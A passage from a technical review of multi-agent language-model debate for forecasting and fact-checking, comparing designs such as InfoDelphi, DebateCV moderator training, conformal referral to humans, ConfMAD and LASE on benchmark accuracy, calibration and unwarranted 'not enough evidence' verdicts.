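where *w* is 0.5 if *m* is above 0.30 and 0.8 otherwise. An average of 70% therefore becomes 50%.

One question was whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. The market had opened after their August summit, so that meeting didn't count. Two agents read coverage of the summit as evidence for "yes" and gave a probability of 97%. The third agent's documents described the summit as a past event with nothing further scheduled, and it gave 3%. After the agents exchanged arguments, the first two checked the dates and dropped to 7% and 8%, close to the correct answer of "no".

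The table compares InfoDelphi with a debate in which all agents read all the evidence and see one another's predictions. Both used GPT-5.4-mini on 231 questions from FutureX and 250 from PolyGym, a set that Li and colleagues built. AUROC measures how well the forecasts separated questions whose answer was "yes" from the rest. The last row shows the score from forecasting each dataset's share of "yes" answers on every question.

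| Method | PolyGym: Brier | Accuracy | AUROC | FutureX: Brier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with identical evidence | 0.182 | 72.0% | 0.711 | 0.243 | 60.2% | 0.694 |
| InfoDelphi, before adjustment | 0.165 | 74.8% | 0.757 | 0.221 | 68.8% | 0.711 |
| InfoDelphi | 0.158 | 74.4% | 0.757 | 0.201 | 70.1% | 0.711 |
| Constant forecast | 0.178 | 76.8% | 0.5 | 0.229 | 64.5% | 0.5 |

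The debate with identical evidence had a worse Brier score than the constant forecast on both datasets, while InfoDelphi had a better one. InfoDelphi also had a higher AUROC, meaning it ranked the questions better. However, always answering "no" would have been right more often than InfoDelphi on PolyGym.

With identical evidence, the agents' disagreement shrank by about three quarters after one exchange, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. InfoDelphi's agents continued to disagree more. But two other comparisons make it less clear how much dividing the evidence contributed. When Li and colleagues gave every agent all the documents but let them share only arguments with citations, not numbers, the PolyGym score before adjustment was 0.1649, almost the same as InfoDelphi's 0.1647. Hiding the numbers may explain most of the gain on PolyGym. On FutureX, InfoDelphi did significantly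 better than this variant (0.221 against 0.243). Applying the same final adjustment to the ordinary debate also narrowed InfoDelphi's lead, which was no longer statistically significant on either dataset.

Dividing documents among agents doesn't add to what the group knows. InfoDelphi gave a 17% chance that the American football player Jaelan Phillips would be traded before the 2025 deadline. He was traded, but none of the documents contained the decisive information. InfoDelphi prompts its agents to move towards the usual rate for similar questions when evidence is weak, which is sensible for a forecast. But a reader who sees only "17%" can't tell whether the documents contained evidence that he would stay or little evidence either way.

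### When agents don't share what they know

InfoDelphi's program forwards a private document once an agent cites it. Agents left to decide what to mention often omit the facts that matter. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with HiddenBench, 65 tasks in which the facts that every agent knows favour a wrong option.

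In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, and the other two each know half of what rules out the tunnel to East Town. The agents have to combine these facts to see that North Hill is the safest choice, but nobody tells them that their information differs.

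Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best groups, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. These figures don't show how often groups fail in ordinary use, because Li, Naito and Shirado chose most of the tasks because they were easy for GPT-4.1 with all the facts and hard without them. Retrieved evidence will seldom be divided among agents in a way that makes the task this hard.

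The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 3.7% of the time, but 92.6% of the time when every agent had to disclose everything in its first message. Adding an agent that summarised each round raised accuracy only to 24.1%, because a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned.

A more selective exchange worked nearly as well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the agents were not told that their information differed.

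HiddenBench groups fail by choosing a wrong option, but poor information sharing can also produce neutral answers. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents checking an order. One knows which of two equally likely connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. If they exchange only these probabilities, both stay at 50%, although together they have enough information to know the answer.

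In 60 checks of this kind, which also covered details such as capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the underlying specifications gave 60. A vote would have the same weakness as combining probabilities. If each agent answers "not enough evidence", a system that counts only verdicts will return a neutral verdict even when the agents' combined evidence settles the question.

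Letting agents ask for what they need can help. In another test, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry mattered, but messages could total only 64 tokens. When the second agent asked first, the system answered all 100 questions correctly, compared with 74 when the first agent sent as many entries as would fit. Writing the table more compactly removed this advantage. Even with a complete table of 1,024 entries, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25 right.

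*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller to decide when agents should ask questions. After each message, the controller estimates how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, and whether the message added anything new. If the group is more than 70% confident in an answer early on but the last message added little evidence, the controller flags the consensus as premature. It can then have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or share a new fact. On tasks like those in HiddenBench, Babu and colleagues report better decisions than with fixed turns, and sometimes better than when every agent sees all the evidence.

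This method's statistical guarantee covers how well each step scores on the controller's own measure of the discussion, not whether the final answer is right. That measure improves as uncertainty and disagreement fall. This suits tasks where the group always has enough evidence, but it could discourage warranted abstention when the evidence leaves a question open.

### Abstaining after the search runs dry

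A system that can search also needs a rule for when to give up. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) proposes one for a system without debate. The system breaks the question into parts, searches for each, and labels every document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant. It keeps a record of the irrelevant documents so that later searches can avoid repeating unproductive ones. If the evidence isn't sufficient, a model lists the gaps, conflicts and failed searches, then uses this list to write the next query.

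The system can answer as soon as it judges the evidence sufficient. It can abstain only after a fixed number of iterations, usually five, and only if important parts of the question still lack support, new results are mostly unhelpful, and the same kinds of search keep failing. DebateCV's moderator, by contrast, can return "not enough evidence" without any new search.

In the Eastmere example, such a system could report that it found no record of the April vote after searching for the minutes, the council's list of decisions and local news from that month. A bare "insufficient evidence" could follow the same search or a single badly worded query. The fuller report also helps a reader judge how much the failed search matters. The ban's absence from a complete list of decisions would count against the claim, but a search that failed because the council's website was offline would provide almost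 no evidence about the ban.

This approach still relies on a model to judge when the evidence is sufficient, and the agents in Debate-Augmented RAG seem to have judged this poorly. Dong, Lin and Ding's results on answerable questions are encouraging. With GPT-4.1-mini, 65.1% of the system's responses on 2WikiMultihopQA contained the correct answer, compared with 51.3% for the best competing method. Without the record of irrelevant documents, the share fell to 60.6%. A sixth iteration made little difference on any of the five benchmarks.

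They don't report how often the system abstained or whether it was right to. All five benchmarks use questions with known answers, so a high score doesn't show that the system can recognise a question it should leave open.

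## Designs that change how the verdict is reached

If a moderator answers "not enough evidence" when the minutes of the Eastmere meeting are already in its packet, it doesn't need another search. Developers have tried to correct such verdicts by training the moderator, adjusting the agents' stated confidence, or adding rules for when to debate and when to ask a person. These changes may move the threshold for committing to an answer, improve discrimination, or affect only how the system reports uncertainty. Accuracy alone often can't show which of these happened.

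### Training the moderator on synthetic debates

He and colleagues wanted to train DebateCV's moderator on debates between human fact-checkers, but no public collection of these exists. They used debates from their own system instead. In the 2025 version, the training had five steps:

1. The untrained system debated the 3,068 claims in AVeriTeC's training set, using the human annotators' evidence.
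2. A program compared the moderator's verdicts with the annotators'. They matched on 2,148 claims and differed on 920.
3. For each of the 920 errors, another model, the Corrector, read the debate and the annotators' verdict, and wrote a justification leading from one to the other.
4. Fine-tuning on the 2,148 matching cases trained the moderator, a Llama 3.1 8B model, to produce the correct verdict and its justification at the end of a debate.
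5. Preference optimisation used the 920 errors. Each gave a pair of responses, the corrected one and the moderator's original one, and training made the first more probable and the second less so.

The 2026 version calls its method Debate-SFT and relies on fine-tuning without the preference step.

On retrieved evidence, the full 2025 training reduced the rate of false "not enough evidence" verdicts to 2.0% and the rate of false "conflicting evidence" verdicts to 1.5%, from 9.4% and 26.2% for the untrained moderator. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 72.0%. The same rough count as before, over 500 claims, shows where the gain came from:

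| Verdict on retrieved evidence | Untrained moderator | Trained moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 267 | 360 |
| Wrong and neutral | about 165 | about 16 |
| Wrong "supported" or "refuted" | about 68 | about 124 |

Training removed about nine in ten of the wrong neutral verdicts, but the moderator also took the wrong side on almost twice as many claims. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong decisions are penalised. Suppose a right decision earns one point and a neutral verdict earns nothing. If training didn't make the moderator better at recognising the 73 claims with a neutral reference verdict, it added between 93 and 166 right decisions and about 56 wrong ones. The trained moderator would then score higher only if the penalty for a wrong decision was below a threshold between 1.7 and 3 points.

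### What the moderator does without evidence

The trained moderator judged 65.0% of claims correctly when neither it nor the debaters had documents, only 4 points above the score for always answering "refuted". The no-evidence results also allow a comparison of the two stages of training. Every system in this table except the last uses Llama 3.1 8B for its final verdict.

| System | Gold evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
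|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained moderator | 68.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Moderator after fine-tuning | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Moderator after fine-tuning and preference step | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuned single agent, no debate | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Always "refuted" | 61.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

Fine-tuning added 12.6 points on gold evidence and 13.8 on retrieved evidence, but only 0.8 without evidence, as one would expect if the moderator had learned to use documents better. The preference step helped most without evidence, adding 18.2 points, compared with 4.8 on retrieved evidence and 2.2 on gold evidence. Most of what the moderator learned from that step must therefore have been something other than how to weigh documents.

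The most likely explanation is the base rate. If the training claims resemble the development set, about three in five are refuted and only one in seven has a neutral label. The untrained moderator overused neutral verdicts, so in many of the 920 pairs the preferred response was probably "refuted" and the rejected one neutral. The training data therefore included few cases in which abstaining was correct. All the synthetic debates also used the annotators' evidence, so there were no cases in which a failed search had left the packet empty.

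The debaters' memorised facts could also explain part of the result, if the preference step taught the moderator to recognise when a debater was recalling one. But before that step, the fine-tuned moderator scored 46.8% with the same debaters, so their knowledge had helped it little.

On retrieved evidence, debate beat the fine-tuned single agent only after the preference step was added. With just a fine-tuned moderator, it scored 3 points below the single agent, and the preference step put it 1.8 points ahead. That lead is nine claims out of 500, and He and colleagues report that it is statistically significant. A debate costs about 2.1 cents per claim, compared with 0.6 cents for an untrained single agent.

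Breaking down the no-evidence verdicts by label would be a simple first test. A moderator that follows the base rate would get nearly all of the 305 refuted claims right and almost none of the 122 supported ones, while one that draws on memory should do well on both.

A stronger test would give the moderator three versions of the packet for each claim: one with documents that support the claim, one with documents edited to refute it, and one without the decisive passages. Because the claim's wording stays the same, neither memory nor the base rate could produce the right verdict on all three. Testing the moderator before and after the preference step would show how much each stage improved its ability to tell the three cases apart and how much the stage only lowered the threshold for committing to a verdict. If the threshold were the problem, developers could retrain the moderator with equal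 numbers of each verdict and include debates over stripped packets whose correct label is "not enough evidence".

### Referring a short list to a person

*From Debate to Decision* leaves the agents untrained and adds a rule for when to act on the outcome of their debate. Its main tests used multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debated each question over four rounds. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers:

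1. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the program averages the three agents' figures.
2. The program does this for *n* held-out questions with known answers. Each question gets the score *s* = 1 − P(correct answer), which is high if the agents together gave the correct answer little chance.
3. The program sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold *q*. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the share of errors that the developer is willing to tolerate.
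4. For a new question, the set contains every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If the set has one option, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person receives the list and decides. If it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

With α at 5%, the set will contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time on average, if the new questions come from the same mix as the held-out ones. This holds even if the agents' probabilities aren't calibrated. If the agents are often confidently wrong, some correct answers in the held-out questions will have very low probabilities, and the threshold will adjust to let such answers into the set.

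Suppose a fact-checker applied this to 99 held-out claims. The threshold would be the 95th score, since 100 × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 0.90, every verdict with a probability of at least 10% goes into the set. For a claim on which the agents average 72% for "refuted", 16% for "not enough evidence", 8% for "supported" and 4% for "conflicting evidence", the reviewer would receive the first two. This is more useful than a neutral verdict alone, because the reviewer can see which way the agents lean and which verdicts they consider unlikely.

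The actual thresholds let in much less probable answers. After the last round of debate, an engineering option needed an average probability of only 0.5% to enter the set, and a legal option only 0.3%. On average, the sets for law questions contained 6.9 of the ten options.

At the end of the debates, the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 586 of 4,158 test questions. The rule would have referred 81.9% of these to a person, along with 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which they unanimously agreed on the right answer. In numbers, a person would have seen about 480 of the wrong answers and about 1,095 of the right ones, while about 106 wrong answers would have escaped referral. The averages hide large differences between subjects:

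| Subject | Wrong consensus referred | Right consensus referred | Coverage | Accuracy of early answers | Accuracy when stopping at consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% | 34.2% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 87.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.9% |

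The coverage and early-answer columns describe a system that answers in the first round where its set has only one option. Coverage is the share of questions it answers by the final round. The last column describes a system that instead answers as soon as the agents agree. Both accuracy columns count only answers given before the final round. The 95% guarantee holds only for a round the developer fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover answering at the first single-option set.

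The rule separated right from wrong consensus well in physics but hardly at all in law, where it referred almost every question. The higher accuracy in law therefore covers only the roughly one question in sixteen that the system answered. *From Debate to Decision* describes such gains as a selection effect, not an improvement in reasoning.

Much simpler rules did about as well. One rule, which referred a question to a person whenever the top answer's average probability was below 95%, flagged 79.4% of the wrong consensus cases and 26.8% of the right ones. It missed about 15 more wrong answers than the conformal rule but made about 175 fewer unnecessary referrals. It scored 1.44 on the discrimination measure *d′*, and the conformal rule scored 1.38. Two other simple rules, with thresholds fitted to the held-out questions, flagged about 80% of wrong answers and 34–35% of right ones. The conformal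 rule adds the guarantee and the list of candidates, but the list is less informative when there are only four possible verdicts.

In claim verification, the conformal rule would treat "not enough evidence" as another possible verdict. If a moderator often gave this verdict on claims that the evidence settles, the errors would show up in the held-out claims, and the threshold would loosen to admit more verdicts per claim. More claims would then go to a person instead of receiving an unwarranted neutral verdict. This suits a newsroom with staff to review them, but it doesn't make the system more likely to decide claims on its own.

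The guarantee also holds only on average over the mix of held-out claims. The sets could contain the right verdict 98% of the time when retrieval works and 80% of the time when it fails, and still meet the 95% target overall. If retrieval failed more often than it had on the held-out claims, coverage could fall below 95%.

### Telling the other agents how sure you are

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* presents ConfMAD, in which two agents exchange confidence scores along with their answers and reasons. Each agent first answers alone. A calibrator, fitted beforehand on questions with known answers, corrects the agent's confidence score, and the other agent receives the corrected score. The agents then respond in turn for two more rounds. If they still disagree, the system takes the more confident agent's answer.

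In the tests, GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. The table shows accuracy when the agents shared no confidence scores, their stated scores, or their stated scores corrected with Platt scaling.

| Benchmark | Partner | None | As stated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGGSM (long calculations) | Llama | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| | Phi | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | Llama | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
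| | Phi | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Llama | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| | Phi | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | Llama | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| | Phi | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Sharing corrected confidence raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and sharing uncorrected confidence raised it by 2.4. Some of the gain could come from the tie-break, since the version without confidence chose at random when the two agents disagreed. But the individual agents also improved: with corrected confidence, for example, the accuracy of Llama's own final answers on MMLU rose from 76.7% to 83.1%.

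Correction mattered more when the confidence came from the probabilities of the words in the answer. On MMLU with Phi-4, when the agents disagreed after their first answers, the correct agent had the higher uncorrected confidence 60.8% of the time. After one exchange, this fell to 27.3% (27 of 99 cases), so choosing the more confident agent would usually have picked the wrong one. With Platt scaling, the figures were 66.8% before the exchange and 57.5% after it.

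ConfMAD fits peer debate better than DebateCV's assigned sides, because an agent told which side to argue can't easily report how likely that side is to be true. In the same experiments, a debate with an affirmative side, a negative side and a moderator did worse than ordinary peer debate in seven of eight comparisons, partly because the negative agent had to argue against answers it would have given itself.

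Sharing confidence also made the agents agree more often, by about 11% on MMLU with Llama. This added agreement isn't a reason to trust the answers more, given what Nguyen and colleagues found about agreement after consultation.

### Combining confidence without counting it twice

A debate produces several confidence figures, two per agent if each answers before and after reading the other. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) presents a way to combine them into one figure for the whole system. A calibrator first corrects each figure. A gate then keeps each agent's original answer unless reading the other agent's reasoning raised that agent's confidence by more than a fitted amount.

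The program then combines the two surviving answers. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be their confidences, with *c*₁ the higher. If the agents agree, the combined confidence is

*c* = *c*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)).

If they disagree, the system gives the first agent's answer with confidence

*c* = *c*₁(1 − *c*₂) / (*c*₁(1 − *c*₂) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₁)).

For agents that are 80% and 70% confident, this gives 90% if they agree and 63% if they don't.

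Both formulas require independent evidence, which agents rarely have after reading each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the log-odds of the result, log(*c* / (1 − *c*)), by a discount *w* fitted on questions with known answers. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At the median, the combined confidence is 81% for the two agents who agree, barely above what the more confident one reported alone, and 59% for the two who disagree.

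When two debaters are equally confident in opposing sides, the formula for disagreement gives exactly 50%, with or without the discount, so it helps a moderator no more than a simple average would.

Elahi and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, with six pairs of open models on each. They measured how accuracy changes as the system withholds its least confident answers. With confidence taken from word probabilities, their method's accuracy, averaged over all levels of withholding, was a median of 2.4 points higher than that of a debate held only when the agents disagreed. With stated confidence, the median gain was 2.2 points. The discount reduced calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with word probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence, but it barely affected discrimination because it left the ranking of answers by confidence almost unchanged. The gain in discrimination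 came from using the gate and the combination together, and neither worked nearly as well alone.

The method had little effect on correctness. Its F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken labels) differed from the better single agent's by −0.9 to +3.4 points, depending on the benchmark and the type of confidence. Ordinary debate lost 3.3 to 8.2 points on four of the five benchmarks and gained 4.4 on MMLU.

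The same paper re-ran ConfMAD, with less favourable results than the original. When it used word probabilities, ConfMAD lost 3.4 to 7.9 points on the four benchmarks where ordinary debate had lost, and gained 4.1 on MMLU. Sharing confidence made almost no difference to the debate. The models were smaller than in the original, at 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the four benchmarks cover yes-or-no questions, stance detection and hate speech, where labels are more open to interpretation. Claim verification labels are also ambiguous, so ConfMAD's gains in mathematics may not carry over.

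All these methods need labelled examples from the kind of task they will face. ConfMAD fits its calibrators separately for each benchmark and doesn't test whether they transfer to others. For fact-checking, the examples would have to match the task in evidence quality as much as in subject. When an agent states 90% confidence, it might be right 85% of the time on complete evidence packets but 50% of the time on packets with gaps. A calibrator fitted on a mix of the two would output a figure in between, which is wrong for both, unless it also received an estimate of whether the evidence was sufficient.

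### Warnings about unanswered questions

Pitre and colleagues tried to predict when an agent that answers "unknown" will fail to recover, either by abstaining again or by copying another agent's answer. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. After each round, the model uses 40 features of the debate, such as how the agents split, who changed their answer and how confident they are, to predict whether the failure will begin in the next round. It doesn't use the text of the arguments.

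The model's AUROC was 0.96, so it nearly always ranked a round just before a failure above other rounds. It warned in time in 74% of the debates that had the failure, and 88% of its warnings were correct. The paper also gives an "accuracy" of 0.89, which is the share of debates in which the model either warned before the failure or correctly gave no warning, not the share of questions the agents answered correctly. A system that never warned would score 0.69, because 69% of the debates didn't have the failure.

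Most of this performance doesn't require a trained model. A rule that warns whenever an agent abstains caught 92% of the failures, and 74% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply an accuracy of about 0.88, almost the same as the random forest's. By definition, the failure begins with an abstention, so it is easier to predict than the AUROC suggests.

Nobody has yet tested what to do after a warning. Pitre and colleagues suggest asking the agents again, which could help if an agent abstained because it overlooked a passage. But if the packet has no answer, the agent would be right to stay undecided, and pressing it might only produce a guess, so starting a new search would be safer. The warning is the same in both situations. It also doesn't indicate whether the final answer is wrong, since the pattern was about as common in correct debates as in incorrect ones.

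### Debating only when a model is unsure

Another way to avoid doubts raised by unnecessary debate is to skip debate when an agent is already confident. In LASE, the system in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a leader first answers alone, and the system returns that answer if the leader is confident. If not, another agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. A second agent can then offer support and a third can act as an expert, but the process stops as soon as the leader is confident enough.

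On 500 mathematics problems, LASE with Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 87.2% correctly, compared with 80.0% for a single answer, 86.4% for a majority vote of seven and 74.8% for debating every problem. LASE used about 1,100 tokens per problem, while debating every problem used 11,800. With GPT-4.1-mini, all four methods scored between 73.0% and 74.2%, so the saving in tokens was more consistent than the gain in accuracy.

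This gate starts a debate if the lowest probability of any token in the answer is below one threshold *or* the highest entropy is above another. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, as a completely ignorant model does, so the rule would send that model's questions to debate and skip only those it answers confidently. This contradicts the paper's description of the gate as avoiding debate both on questions the model has mastered and on those about which it is completely ignorant. Skipping the second kind would be valuable when evidence is thin, because debate has nothing to add there.

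The theory behind LASE shows why this matters. It puts the gain in accuracy over the leader alone at no less than

P(leader unsure) × ρ × δ,

where ρ is the chance that at least one of the agents consulted has a correct answer to contribute, and δ is how much reading it improves the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure about 40% of questions, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the gain is at least 4 points. When the packet doesn't settle a claim and the agents don't remember the answer, ρ is close to zero and so is the guaranteed gain. The formula also assumes that the leader is no worse off when none of the others is right. The debates in which agents abandoned correct answers make that doubtful.

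A gate for retrieved evidence would need to check both whether the packet is sufficient and whether the model is confident. If the packet is insufficient, the system should search again or abstain, regardless of the model's confidence. Debate makes most sense when the packet seems sufficient but the model is still unsure. With the New Zealand abortion claim, for example, the evidence contained the decisive provision, but a single agent had overlooked it. LASE's benchmarks can't test such a gate because every question has a known answer and the system can't abstain.

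### How the designs compare

The designs address different parts of the problem. "Reporting" in the table means that the design changes what the system communicates about its doubts.

| Design | What it changes | Main evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator training | Threshold, and probably discrimination in the fine-tuning stage | Accuracy on retrieved evidence rose from 53.4% to 72.0%, but reached 65.0% with no evidence | The moderator takes sides on claims it should leave open |
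| Conformal sets | Threshold for acting alone, and reporting | Referred 81.9% of wrong and 31.9% of right consensus answers | A person has to review nearly everything in hard subjects |
| Shared confidence (ConfMAD) | Discrimination between competing answers | Gained 2.9–4.8 points in the original tests, but lost on four of five benchmarks in a re-run | A confident but wrong agent persuades the other |
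| Gated and discounted confidence | Discrimination and reporting | Better ranking of answers, and calibration error nearly halved by the discount | The fitted values fail when the quality of the evidence changes |
| Early warning | Reporting during the debate | AUROC of 0.96, but a one-line rule does about as well | Developers respond to a justified "unknown" by forcing a guess |
| Confidence gate (LASE) | Which questions the agents debate | More accurate than constant debate on mathematics with Gemini, at about a tenth of the tokens | Debate starts on questions where nobody has the evidence |

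Only He and colleagues counted false neutral verdicts before and after their change. The other designs might reduce unwarranted neutrality, but their tests used questions with a definite answer and didn't vary how much evidence the agents had.

Some of the designs could offset each other's weaknesses. Moderator training, like the replacement rule in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, mainly produces more decisions, so it is most dangerous when the evidence is missing. A conformal rule fitted partly on claims with incomplete packets could catch some of those decisions. If the moderator confidently answered "refuted" on such claims whatever the packet contained, the sets would have to include other verdicts to reach 95% coverage, and more claims would go to a person. Those held-out claims would need labels that reflect what the packet supports, because AVeriTeC's own labels would count "refuted"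 as correct on about three in five of them even with an empty packet.
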